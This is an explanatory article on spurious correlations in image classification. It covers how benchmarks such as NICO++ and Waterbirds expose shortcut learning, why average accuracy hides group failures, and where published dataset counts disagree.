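# Spurious correlations in image classification: how NICO++ and similar benchmarks expose systematic failures

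## What a spurious correlation is and why average accuracy hides it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "bird" or "airplane", to a picture. A training procedure adjusts the program until its labels agree with those in a collection of labelled pictures. A spurious correlation is a link between a class and some other property of the images that holds in that collection but does not define the class. For example, if most of the pictures with grass show birds, grass predicts "bird" well, and a classifier can score highly by detecting grass. That classifier may then mislabel a duck on a lake as a ship.

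In *FACTS*, Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) deliberately created spurious correlations by selecting photographs from NICO++, a collection that labels both the object and its surroundings. They made six pairings of object and surroundings, so that, for example, most grass pictures showed a bird and most rock pictures showed a mammal.

In their setup, the class, or label to predict, is "bird". The context, which is whatever surrounds or accompanies the object, is grass (NICO++ uses the word "domain"). A core feature is a property of the object that makes the label correct, such as the bird's shape. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a spurious correlation and fails where the correlation is absent. The correlation is in the data, but the shortcut is in the classifier, so a classifier trained on data with a spurious correlation does not necessarily learn a shortcut.

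Images that share a class and a context form a group, such as birds on grass, birds in water, or mammals on rock. Six classes and six contexts make 36 groups. In six of these groups, the context is the usual one for the class. Images in those six groups are called bias-aligned, and images in the other 30 are called bias-conflicting.

### When a context counts as spurious

Yenamandra and colleagues give a condition with two parts. The context must be easier to learn than the label, and most images with that context must carry one particular label. For a context a and its associated class M(a), the second part reads:

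(number of images with context a and class M(a)) ÷ (number of images with context a) ≥ β

The fraction on the left is the correlation strength. The threshold β is typically 0.7 or more in their experiments, and their three NICO++ settings have strengths of about 75%, 90% and 95%.

This fraction is easy to reverse by accident. *ConceptScope* (2025), a later paper on dataset bias that uses the same three settings, describes the percentages as the share of each class that shows the associated context, which is a different quantity. In the 90% setting, 616 of the 676 dimly lit training images (91%) show plants, but only 616 of the 747 plant images in the training set (82%) are dimly lit.

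The condition is a working test, and not everyone would accept it as a definition. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) found that very few papers in their first sample of 65 relied on causal theory. Machine-learning researchers tended instead to object to a correlation on one of four practical grounds: it is irrelevant to the task, it does not generalise to new data, a human would not use it, or using it does harm. One of these objections can apply without the others. For example, grass is good evidence of a cow in much of the world, so a classifier that uses it may generalise tolerably well and still not do what its developer wanted.

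*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a spurious correlation as one between the target and any feature that is not relevant to solving the task as intended. The strength of the correlation should not be part of the definition, since even a perfect correlation can be spurious. The survey also describes networks that learn a shortcut no easier than the core feature, which counts against requiring that a spurious feature be easier to learn. Relevance depends on the task. If the aim were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be the core feature and the plumage would be irrelevant. Someone therefore has to decide what the label is supposed to mean before counting images can show that a context is spurious.

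### Backgrounds, conditions and companions

Contexts supply three kinds of cues. The first is the background scene, such as the grass, rock and water in the example. The second is a condition such as dim lighting or autumn, which can alter the whole picture, including the pixels of the object itself. Cropping a photograph to the bird removes most of the grass but does not brighten a dark photograph. The third is a co-occurring object, a separate thing with its own shape that tends to appear alongside the class.

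UrbanCars, a benchmark of composite pictures, combines two of these kinds. The task is to tell urban cars from country cars. Each picture has an urban or a country background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) point out in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* that every additional cue multiplies the number of groups. Two car types, two backgrounds and two kinds of second object make eight groups, and a classifier must rely on neither cue to do well in all of them.

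The division is rough. *NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) also includes actions, colours and camera angles among the contexts specific to single classes. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where the usual task is to recognise blond hair, the misleading cue is the person's gender, which is not really part of the surroundings. Real photographs can also combine several cues. Yenamandra and colleagues assume that an image has at most one spurious context, which they admit is a simplification. A photograph of a bird on grass in autumn, for example, has two, the grass and the season.

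Spurious correlations enter a dataset mostly through ordinary habits of collection. People photograph cows where cows usually stand, and they prefer well-lit pictures with the subject in the centre. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial recognition service a photo of a cow in an alpine pasture, and it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. Search results reflect the same habits, since a search for "dog" alone returns whatever settings are common and rank highly. To find unusual combinations for NICO++, Zhang and colleagues had to use specific queries such as "dog sitting on grass", and they kept about 232,000 of more than a million downloaded images.

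Images can also carry traces of where they were collected. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. Its error rate was 19% at the sites it was trained on and 41% at new ones. The background is a likely cause, but probably not the only one. When they cropped the pictures to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new sites was still more than double. Bell and Wang describe a 2018 case in which a pneumonia classifier used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of chest X-rays. The token's position differed slightly between hospitals, and so did the prevalence of pneumonia.

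Better sampling would remove only some of these correlations. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates correlations that the sampling creates, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures, from those already present in the world. Waterbirds spend more time on water, so even a perfectly random sample of the world's birds would contain that correlation. Concern about how datasets are collected is much older than current classifiers. Torralba and Efros (2011) complained in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* that some datasets meant to represent the visual world had become "closed worlds unto themselves".

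### What a context-only rule scores

With six classes, six contexts and a correlation strength of 95%, a rule can ignore the object, return "bird" for grass, "mammal" for rock, and so on, and still be right on 95% of the images in each context. Its accuracy on new data with the same bias is therefore 95%, however common each context is. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) reaches the same result in a theoretical model, where a network that has learned only the spurious feature has a test accuracy equal to the probability that the feature matches the label.

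In the test set of Yenamandra and colleagues, every class appears equally often in every context, with 50 images in each of the 36 groups and 1,800 in total. The rule is right on the 300 images in the six bias-aligned groups and wrong on the other 1,500. Its accuracy is 16.7%, the same as random guessing.

Nothing about the rule changed between the two tests. Average accuracy is a weighted mean of the accuracy on bias-aligned and on bias-conflicting images, and the test set supplies the weights. At 95% strength the conflicting images have a weight of 0.05. With balanced groups they have a weight of five sixths. Three invented classifiers show how much the weights can conceal (all figures are percentages, except the gap, which is in percentage points):

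| Classifier | Bias-aligned images | Bias-conflicting images | Average, 95% strength | Average, balanced groups | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the context | 100 | 0 | 95.0 | 16.7 | 100 |
| Uses context and object | 98 | 50 | 95.6 | 58.0 | 48 |
| Uses only the object | 95 | 95 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 0 |

A developer who tests on held-out images from the same collection sees only the fourth column. The useless classifier and the sound one tie there, and the half-broken one scores slightly higher, so average accuracy can favour the shortcut. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proves a version of this for regression models, where relying on a spurious feature can improve performance on data from the training distribution.

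The last column is the accuracy gap, which is accuracy on bias-aligned images minus accuracy on bias-conflicting images. The other common measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any single group. For the context-only rule it is 0%, because the rule is never right in 30 of the groups. Both measures require enough bias-conflicting images. A test set of 1,800 images with the 95% bias would contain only 90, or three per conflicting group if they were spread evenly.

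Some papers use "gap" differently, to mean the difference between average and worst-group accuracy. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses worst-group accuracy as its main measure and tries to shrink this gap. For the context-only rule, the gap in this sense is 95 points on the biased data but 16.7 on the balanced data, because the average falls. The difference in accuracy between aligned and conflicting images is 100 points on both.

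Trained networks are less extreme than the invented rule, but they show the same pattern. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) measured it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* using Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which waterbirds mostly appear on water and landbirds on land. With standard training (empirical risk minimisation), which minimises the average loss over the training set with no correction for groups, the network reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in its worst group. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The average can stay high because some groups are very small. Only 56 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images show a waterbird on land, and failing on 40% of a group with that share lowers the average by about half a percentage point.

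Accuracy on the training images would not have revealed the problem either, because those networks classified at least 99.9% of them correctly even in the worst group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports the same pattern. Its classifiers often fitted the rare groups perfectly in training, yet their worst-group accuracy on unseen data was below 10% in several cases. The experimenters had tuned these classifiers by average accuracy on validation images that also contained the bias.

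General benchmark scores are a poor substitute for worst-group accuracy. Sarridis and colleagues compared 194 models trained on images paired with text. Three scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet, the standard test of recognition across 1,000 classes, but their worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars were 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%. ImageNet and UrbanCars are different tasks, so this is weaker evidence about averages than the Waterbirds result, where both numbers come from one task. It is still relevant to the common practice of picking a model by its ImageNet score.

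### Systematic failures and scattered errors

A low score in some group is only interesting if the mistakes have something in common. Imagine two classifiers that each get 90 of the 1,800 balanced test images wrong, so both are 95% accurate. One spreads its errors over all 36 groups, with two or three in each. The other makes 45 of them on birds in water and 45 on birds in dim light. The second classifier is wrong on nine out of ten images in those two groups, so people who photograph birds in water would find it unreliable.

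A systematic failure is a describable set of images on which the classifier repeatedly fails. The description must pick out images without reference to whether the classifier got them right. "Birds in water" does this, so the claim that a classifier fails on birds in water can be tested on new photographs. A set made by collecting 45 misclassified pictures has a 100% failure rate by construction, which is no help in predicting whether the classifier will fail on another picture. *GH-ESD* (2025), a paper on the automatic search for systematic failures, treats waterbirds on land and landbirds on water as the two "error-prone slices" of Waterbirds, where a slice is a subset of images that share a description.

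Not all systematic failures come from spurious correlations. Beery and colleagues list motion blur, poor illumination, camouflage and animals half hidden by bushes among the difficulties of camera-trap pictures. A classifier that fails on blurred animals of every species fails systematically, but if blur is equally common in all classes, it doesn't predict any of them, so the classifier can't use it as a shortcut. A spurious correlation produces a more specific pattern, in which errors are concentrated in images whose context is typical of another class and the classifier tends to predict that class, as when it labels a duck on a lake as a ship.

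## Why training settles on the context instead of the object

Standard training lowers the average loss using any feature that helps, whether it belongs to the object or the background. This can produce a shortcut. For example, in a hypothetical set of 1,000 training images of cows and birds, 950 show the usual context, grass for cows and water for birds. The other 50 are bias-conflicting.

### How the loss leads to a shortcut

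The usual loss for one image is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the true class. Training changes the network's weights in many small steps, and an image's effect on each step is proportional to 1 − p. Images that the network already classifies correctly and with confidence therefore have little effect on what it learns next.

At the start, the untrained network gives p of about 0.5 for every image, so the average loss is about 0.69 and each image pulls with a strength of about 0.5. All 1,000 images pull towards using the animal's shape, for a total of 500. For the background, 950 images pull towards using it and 50 pull against it, for a net total of 450. The animal's shape would have a slight advantage if both features were equally easy to extract, but a large area of green or blue is easier to detect than a cow in any pose. The same pull therefore produces faster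 progress on the background, and the network learns the background first.

Suppose the network now relies on the background alone and gives a probability of 0.95 to the class associated with that background. The average loss has fallen to about 0.20. Each aligned image pulls with a strength of 0.05 and each conflicting image with 0.95. Their pulls on the background cancel out at 47.5 in each direction, so training neither strengthens nor weakens the shortcut. The total pull towards the animal has dropped from 500 to 95, and half of it comes from the 50 conflicting images.

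A large network can fit those 50 images by learning what cows and birds look like, or it can memorise each image using details that don't help with any other, such as a branch in one corner. Once it has memorised all 50, further training does very little to make it rely on the animal, so it keeps applying the background rule to new images.

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) observed the early part of this process on Waterbirds. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, and every few epochs (passes through the training set) they recorded its raw class scores for landbirds on land, using the whole picture, the bird alone and the background alone. The scores from the background levelled off much sooner than those from the bird. Researchers call this simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to prefer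 simple features and learn them before complex ones.

Fazla and Hashemi also prove a condition under which the context dominates early training:

β_s (2α − 1) > β_c

Here α is the share of bias-aligned images, and β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features. While the condition holds, training has an initial period in which the expected loss is below ln 2 (about 0.69) on aligned images and above it on conflicting ones, where the network does worse than a coin toss. In the invented case, the factor 2α − 1 is 450/500, or 0.9. With 95% aligned images, the spurious feature needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. With 75% it must be twice as strong, and with 50% no strength is enough.

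The proof covers only the start of training in an idealised, very wide network. It also does not strictly define "strength", so nobody can compute the two β values for a new set of photographs and use them to predict the outcome.

The evidence for memorisation is less direct. The Waterbirds network of Sagawa and colleagues fitted nearly all its rare training images but still failed on many new ones, which is what memorisation would produce. Memorisation also hampers many methods for finding bias-conflicting images. These methods search the training images that a network gets wrong, and *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) points out that a network that fits its training set perfectly gets none wrong.

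Memorisation is probably not the whole explanation. In experiments on artificial data made of true-or-false features, *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that when the correlation was high, the weights on the spurious feature stayed large even after the network had learned the core feature confidently. Such a network can recognise the object and still classify the image by its context. Retraining on more balanced data reduced those weights.

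In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) found that networks with more parameters, and so more capacity to memorise, did not always pick up spurious correlations more easily, contrary to what Sagawa and others had reported in 2020.

In Waterbirds, the background is simple and matches the label in most training images, and the bird takes up less of the picture than its surroundings. Models could therefore fail because the background is simple, because it usually matches the label, or because the bird is hard to recognise. To separate these explanations, an experiment has to vary one factor and hold the other two fixed.

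### The cow-and-bird experiment

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, looked for the influence of simple cues inside the network, using a measure called prediction depth. At every layer, they find the 29 training images whose internal representations are most similar to that of the image being classified, and take a vote among their classes. The prediction depth is the first layer after which the vote no longer changes. Early layers tend to respond to easy features and later layers to harder ones, so a low depth suggests that an easy feature was enough to settle the answer.

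One test used a two-class problem drawn from NICO++. The training images showed mostly cows on grass and birds on water, with a correlation strength of 0.9. A ResNet-18 reached 97.2% accuracy on these images. The histogram of prediction depths had a suspicious peak at the first layer, and heat maps of the image regions behind that layer's predictions mostly covered the background. Accuracy was 59.9% on test images with the pairing flipped, which showed cows on water and birds on grass.

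A rule that used only the background would be wrong on nearly all the flipped images, so the right comparison for 59.9% is a score near zero, not the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. The network must have used the animal to some extent.

The flipped images were also difficult in their own right. When Murali and colleagues trained on equal numbers of cows and birds in both settings, the depths moved towards later layers and accuracy on the flipped test rose to 80.2%, still well below the 99.1% on the balanced training images. Removing the correlation therefore eliminated about 20 points of the original failure and left roughly another 20. This split is approximate because each figure is a single value with no range over repeated runs. For a second NICO++ pair, dogs outdoors and lizards on rock, accuracy was 87.2% in training and 63.9% with the pairing flipped.

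### What prediction depth predicts and where it misleads

Murali and colleagues claim that a spurious feature is harmful only if it is easier than the core feature for the network being trained. They tested this with pairs of small pictures stacked like the halves of a domino. The lower picture was the core feature, the upper one was the spurious feature, and the two agreed perfectly in training. They blanked out the upper picture at test time. In the table, each accuracy is an average over four runs of a ResNet-18, and a higher mean depth indicates a harder picture.

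| Core picture (mean depth) | Spurious cue (mean depth) | Accuracy without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (3.9) | Planes and cars (6.8) | 99.0% |
| Clothing (3.9) | Digits (2.2) | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Planes and cars (6.8) | 98.3% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Digits (2.2) | 50.5% |
| Digits (2.2) | Planes and cars (6.8) | 99.5% |
| Digits (2.2) | Characters marked with a white patch (1.1) | 68.8% |

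The cue was equally frequent in all six rows, so frequency can't explain the differences. A cue that matched the label every time had almost no effect when it was harder to learn than the object, but almost completely determined the predictions when it was clearly easier. This is good evidence that a strong correlation is not enough to create a shortcut.

The prediction is weaker in the last row, where the two depths are close. Accuracy there had a standard deviation of 20 points across runs that differed only in their random starting weights. When the depths are this close, prediction depth is not enough to predict which feature a particular network will use.

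An early peak indicates an easy feature, which may be a core feature rather than a spurious one. Plain handwritten digits, for example, have a mean depth of 2.2 with no spurious cue. Murali and colleagues advise suspicion when the peak is early and the task should be difficult, so someone has to judge how difficult the task should be. In a 121-layer network trained for one epoch to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, a task that is challenging even for radiologists, they found suspicious peaks at layers 4 and 40. The heat maps highlighted chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. The network separated healthy from ill patients much better when the ill patients had a drain, with an area under the curve of 0.94, compared with 0.74 when they did not (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing).

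The lack of a peak is only weak evidence that the training set contains no spurious cues. The histogram covers the whole set, so a cue that occurs in ten of 50,000 images would not visibly change it.

### How predictive a cue is and how easy it is to extract

The domino experiments varied how easily a network could extract a feature but held the correlation at 100%. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) varied both ease of extraction, which it calls availability, and how reliably a feature indicates the label, which it calls predictivity.

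Their basic experiment uses lists of 100 numbers instead of pictures. Each list mixes a core feature, which indicates the right label 90% of the time, with a shortcut feature that does so at most that often. To make the shortcut more available, they multiply its values by a factor before mixing. Even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut a little here, since it carries some information, so they define shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the ideal classifier's.

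When Hermann and colleagues trained networks on two features that were each 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When that feature was amplified enough, they relied more on it even if it was less predictive. The bias grew as layers were added, and networks without nonlinear units showed little of it.

In their mathematical analysis, a simple two-layer nonlinear network relies more on whichever feature has the larger product a × μ, where a is the amplification and μ is how far each class lies from the dividing line, in standard deviations. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a μ of 1.28, and 85% to 1.04. By this rule, the 85% feature wins once its amplification is about 1.24 times that of the 90% feature. The derivation relies on several approximations, so the exact threshold should not be taken literally for a deep image network. Still, Fazla and Hashemi's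 condition has the same form, multiplying the cue's strength by a term for its frequency. If that is right, a cue's simplicity and frequency multiply together, so more of one can make up for less of the other.

Hermann and colleagues then tested images in which they drew a circle and a square, with the colour of each carrying one of the features. A ResNet-18 relied too heavily on the circle when the circle had four times the area of the square, even if its colour predicted the class less reliably. Backgrounds usually fill more of a photograph than objects do, so size alone may explain part of their influence.

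In experiments on Waterbirds, researchers fixed the predictivity of the bird at 99% and raised that of the background. Accuracy on bias-conflicting images fell much further than it would for an ideal classifier. They then made the background harder to extract, without changing how often it matched the label, by enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour. Accuracy on the conflicting images rose each time. These results are the most convincing evidence that ease of extraction is a separate cause, because they come from pictures of birds and the correlation stayed the same. Enlarging the bird, however, also made the object easier to extract.

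### How few images are enough

Cues that occur in very few training images can also influence a network. Yang and colleagues recall a face classifier whose training set contained a photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier then gave a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to any picture with a pink background.

To measure this, they added an artificial pattern to a few randomly chosen images of one class, in training sets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. After training, they added the same pattern to test images and counted those whose predicted probability for that class rose by more than 0.1. When the pattern was random noise over the whole picture, one to three marked training images were enough for a clear increase. Small, localised patterns generally had a weaker effect. Accuracy on unmarked test images hardly changed, so the problem would not have shown up in an ordinary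 test.

Noise patterns are much more uniform than natural contexts such as autumn or rock, so Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with NICO++. They removed every training image with one context, such as autumn, then put back a few that all showed the same class, such as airplanes. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 for 20 epochs and counted how many autumn pictures of other classes it labelled as airplanes. Putting back ten images, less than 0.02% of the training set, significantly changed this count in five of nine combinations of class and context.

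At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result in every 20 trials, so it doesn't explain five out of nine. But the change in the other four was too small to detect, and a significant change can still be small. The context was also rare, but every training image that contained it belonged to the target class, a correlation strength of 100%. In the cow-and-bird data, by contrast, a tenth of the images contradicted the cue. Frequency can mean how many images contain a cue or how consistently the cue goes with one class. This experiment shows only that a cue found in very few images can affect the model when it always goes with the same class.

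Yang and colleagues reduced the effect of their artificial patterns by adding noise to the inputs or by using weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but neither method removed the effect completely. In their theory of regression, Bombari and Mondelli also treat the strength of such a penalty as one of the main influences on spurious correlations.

### Hard images and the pruning result

Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, found that the images carrying the cue are far from interchangeable, although all these experiments treat them that way. They first trained a network on the unmodified images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. After ten epochs they measured how far the network's output for each image was from the correct answer, and used that distance as the difficulty of the object. Then they drew a line through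 the middle of 100 images of one class (2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set) and trained a new network.

When the line was in the 100 easiest training images, the model misclassified almost no test images of another class that contained the same line. When it was in the 100 hardest, the model misclassified almost all of them. The cue and the number of images were the same, so neither simplicity nor frequency can explain the difference. Shortcut use also rose more than proportionally as Mulchandani and Kim moved the line to harder groups of images.

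This fits the account of the loss given above. The network soon gives an easy image a p close to 1 from the object alone, and the image then has little effect on the weights. A hard image keeps a high loss, which the network can reduce by using the line. The timing also fits this account. Networks trained with the line in easy images relied on it in the first half of training and then overcame that reliance, while those trained with the line in hard images did not overcome it.

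The result also held when they removed images instead of marking them. They trained a classifier to tell men from women in CelebA, using 2,500 images of men with eyeglasses and none of women with eyeglasses. Removing the 10% of those images that were hardest to classify greatly improved accuracy on women with eyeglasses. Removing the easiest images instead did not improve it, even when they removed 97% and left only about 75 images of men with eyeglasses.

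A test on text shows that a spurious cue can lower accuracy even when it appears only in easy examples. The task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the cue was the word "never" at the end of 100 of the 191,504 examples. Adding the cue to the easiest examples lowered worst-group accuracy from 67.4% to 55.2%, while adding it to the hardest lowered it to 1.0%.

### Whether the two results agree

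Yang and colleagues and Mulchandani and Kim agree that a handful of images can create a shortcut, but they seem to disagree about whether any handful will do. One to three random images were enough in Yang and colleagues' study, while 100 easy images did almost nothing in Mulchandani and Kim's. Hard images picked by chance cannot explain the difference, because three random images have only a 27% chance of including one from the hardest tenth of their class. Many of the runs with one to three images must therefore have marked only ordinary ones.

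The set-ups probably explain more of the difference. Yang and colleagues counted a rise of 0.1 in a probability, which can happen long before the predicted class changes, whereas Mulchandani and Kim counted only misclassifications. Noise over the whole picture is also a stronger signal than a line in one colour channel. Most plausibly, a model can learn a very strong cue without hard images, but whether it learns a weaker one depends on how difficult the images are. Natural contexts are probably weaker cues, so the four NICO++ combinations without a significant effect may have involved ten easy photographs. Sorting the photographs by difficulty before choosing the ten would test this, but neither study did that.

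An image's difficulty becomes hard to measure once the bias is strong. In the CelebA experiment, men with eyeglasses were spread evenly from the easiest images to the hardest, so removing the hardest images of each class also removed the harmful ones without requiring labels for the eyeglasses. In Waterbirds, the images that contain the cue are mostly in the easier half because the background makes them easy. The hardest images are mostly bias-conflicting, so removing them would make the correlation stronger.

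Mulchandani and Kim therefore needed group labels for Waterbirds. They removed hard images only from the groups where the background matched the bird, and worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8% to 90.9%. This gain is weaker evidence for the role of hard images than the CIFAR-10 experiment, because removing these images also weakens the correlation between background and bird.

Fazla and Hashemi found that the background also affects the difficulty score itself. On Waterbirds, an image's score changed considerably when they removed the background from the dataset, so a common-looking bird could count as harder than an unusual one just because of its background. Mulchandani and Kim avoided this on CIFAR-10 by scoring the images before they added the line. A NICO++ photograph of a cow on a beach has no version without the beach, so a high score may mean that the cow is hard to recognise or only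 that the beach is unusual for cows.

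## Building a test with a known bias: NICO++ and the alternatives

To test whether a classifier relies on context, an experimenter needs images labelled for both object and context, and must know how strongly the two are correlated in the training data. Few ordinary datasets meet these requirements. Researchers have built suitable ones by selecting photographs that have both labels, pasting objects onto new backgrounds, using an existing bias in a collection, or generating images to specification. NICO++ is the main source of photographs for the selection method.

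### What NICO++ contains

Zhang and colleagues chose 80 categories: 40 animals, 12 plants, 14 vehicles and 14 labeled "substance". Ten contexts are common to all 80 and cover nature, seasons, human surroundings and lighting. Each common context groups several narrower ones. For example, "water" includes swimming, being in a pool and being in a river. Every category also has ten contexts of its own. Most common contexts have at least 200 images, and most category-specific ones have at least 50.

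NICO++ collected images through more than 32,000 searches for combinations of category and context, and two annotators checked each downloaded image. The roughly 232,000 images that both accepted have more trustworthy labels than raw search results, but they still came from pictures that search engines rank highly.

Zhang and colleagues built NICO++ to study domain generalisation, which means training on some contexts and testing on unseen ones. Several earlier datasets for this purpose had only four to six domains, so researchers usually held out one at a time. NICO++ has enough contexts to hold out several. Its design does not tie a context such as grass to a class such as birds, so when a study reports a strong spurious correlation in NICO++, it comes mainly from how that study sampled the images.

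### Tying each class to a context

Yenamandra and colleagues used the six common contexts whose labels were public. To get enough images in every group, they merged 36 of the 80 categories into six broad classes. The mammal class combines 16 categories, from elephants to squirrels, while the plant class has only flowers, sunflowers and cacti. The three transport classes are airways (aircraft and hot air balloons), waterways (boats) and landways (road vehicles and trains).

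They then tied each class to one context. First they set aside random images for the balanced test set. From the rest they took every bias-aligned image and added only as many bias-conflicting images as the chosen correlation strength allowed. A random fifth of the result became the validation set, which therefore has the same bias as the training set. These are the training counts for the version called 90%, with the aligned groups in bold:

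| Context | Mammals | Birds | Plants | Airways | Waterways | Landways | Share of context held by its class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | **2,552** | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 91.1% |
| Grass | 24 | **1,280** | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 91.4% |
| Dim lighting | 12 | 12 | **616** | 12 | 12 | 12 | 91.1% |
| Outdoor | 16 | 16 | 16 | **879** | 16 | 16 | 91.7% |
| Water | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | **1,063** | 20 | 91.4% |
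| Autumn | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | **1,104** | 91.3% |
| Share of class found in its context | 96.5% | 91.5% | 82.5% | 87.4% | 89.6% | 90.0% | |

Every combination occurs in training, so the classifier has seen birds in water, but only 20 times. The balanced test set contains no new combinations, so it is a milder change than the one NICO++ was designed for, and a measure from Zhang and colleagues shows by how much. They define covariate shift, a change in which images occur, through the largest difference it can make to how often two classifiers disagree. With a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and no limit on the classifiers, it reduces to

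½ ∫ |p_train(x) − p_test(x)| dx

where p(x) is the probability density of image x. The value is 0 for identical distributions and 1 when no image could come from both, as with a wholly new context. In the 90% version, the aligned groups make up 91.3% of the training set and 16.7% of the test set. If images within a group come from the same distribution in both sets, the shift is the difference between these shares, about 0.75.

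Most of the pairings are arbitrary, which makes it easier to tell where a classifier learned them. Plants have no special link with dim light outside this dataset, so a classifier that connects the two probably learned to do so from these images. Boats and water are an exception. Yenamandra and colleagues started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which probably contains many images of boats on water, so the networks may have already learned that link.

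The unequal group sizes make it harder to compare contexts. Each conflicting group has 50 training images on rock but only 12 in dim light. If a classifier does worse on birds in dim light than on birds on rock, darkness may be a stronger cue, or 12 examples may be too few. The classes are also unequal in size. Mammals make up 32% of the training images and plants 9%, so a poor score for plants in water could reflect the rarity of plants as well as the influence of the water.

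The three versions differ in how many conflicting images they include. The procedure implies that all three share the 7,494 aligned training images of the 90% version, and the figures below rely on that assumption.

| Name of version | Training images | Bias-conflicting images | Average per conflicting group | Actual correlation strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 9,349 | 1,855 | 62 | 80% |
| 90% | 8,209 | 715 | 24 | 91% |
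| 95% | 7,839 | 345 | 12 | 96% |

The names understate the bias because the conflicting images number about 25%, 10% or 5% of the aligned images, not of the total. The error is small at 95% but noticeable at 75%, where an accurate name would require about 2,500 conflicting images.

Yenamandra and colleagues found that the accuracy gap widens from the 75% version to the 95% version. In this design, a more reliable cue always comes with fewer counterexamples, so the result does not show which of the two widens the gap. An experimenter could separate them by keeping the conflicting images fixed and varying the number of aligned ones.

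### Share of the context and share of the class

In the table of group counts, the percentage of a context's images that belong to its paired class is nearly the same for every context, but the percentage of a class's images that show its paired context ranges from 82.5% to 96.5%. The second percentage is higher for large classes because a few dozen conflicting images are a small fraction of a class with thousands of aligned ones.

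*What could go wrong?* (Csurka, Hayes and colleagues, 2024), a paper on describing a model's failures in words, reports validation counts that show the same thing for the 95% version. Of the 673 rock images, 638 show mammals, a correlation strength of 94.8%. Those 638 images make up 97.9% of the 652 mammal images.

The 95% usually quoted for Waterbirds is the share of each class that appears on its matching background. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) lists 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land among the 4,795 training images, which leaves 1,057 waterbirds on water. Land is a much more reliable cue than water, because landbirds make up 98% of the land images and waterbirds only 85% of the water images.

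Yenamandra and colleagues list Waterbirds at 95% in a column they define as the average share of a context's images that belong to its usual class. By that definition, the figure is about 92%. The difference is modest, but the 95% listed for Waterbirds and the 95% for NICO++ do not represent the same amount of bias.

Even the basic counts vary slightly between papers. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) gives 1,018 waterbirds on water and a training total of 4,756, both 39 lower than the usual figures.

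### An error in published counts, and other versions of NICO++

Csurka and colleagues use levels of 75%, 85% and 95%. They say they follow the splits of Yenamandra and colleagues, whose levels include 90% but not 85%. The validation counts that Csurka and colleagues print for 85% and 95% are identical in all 36 groups. The counts for 75% are different but also look wrong. They add up to 2,166 images, whereas Yenamandra and colleagues report 2,349 for that level. In the same column, 638 of the 733 rock images (87%) show mammals.

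The counts in the 75% column are close to what the original procedure would produce at 85%. There are 290 conflicting images, or 15.5% of the 1,876 aligned ones. At 75% there should be about 469. The most likely explanation is that the 85% counts are in the 75% column, the 95% counts appear twice, and the real 75% counts are missing.

The caption also appears to swap two contexts, pairing airways with autumn and landways with outdoor. The group sizes support the original pairing, because the 220 aligned airway images are a quarter of the 879 outdoor images in training, and the 277 landway images are about a quarter of the 1,104 autumn images.

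The printed counts don't show whether the mistake is only in the table or also in the data files. If it is only in the table, the models were trained at the stated levels and the findings are unaffected. If it is also in the files, the results labelled 85% come from 95% data and those labelled 75% come from 85% data. Comparing these results with other papers at "75%" therefore requires counting the images in the split files first. The 95% column is the safest, since its total of 1,981 is only two more than in the original.

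*GH-ESD* still used the original 75%, 90% and 95% versions in December 2025, but other studies sample NICO++ differently. Murali and colleagues used two classes, cow and bird, with a strength of 0.9. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses four pairs of vehicle classes. *ShortcutProbe* uses a ten-class version of the older NICO, a separate dataset whose contexts vary by category.

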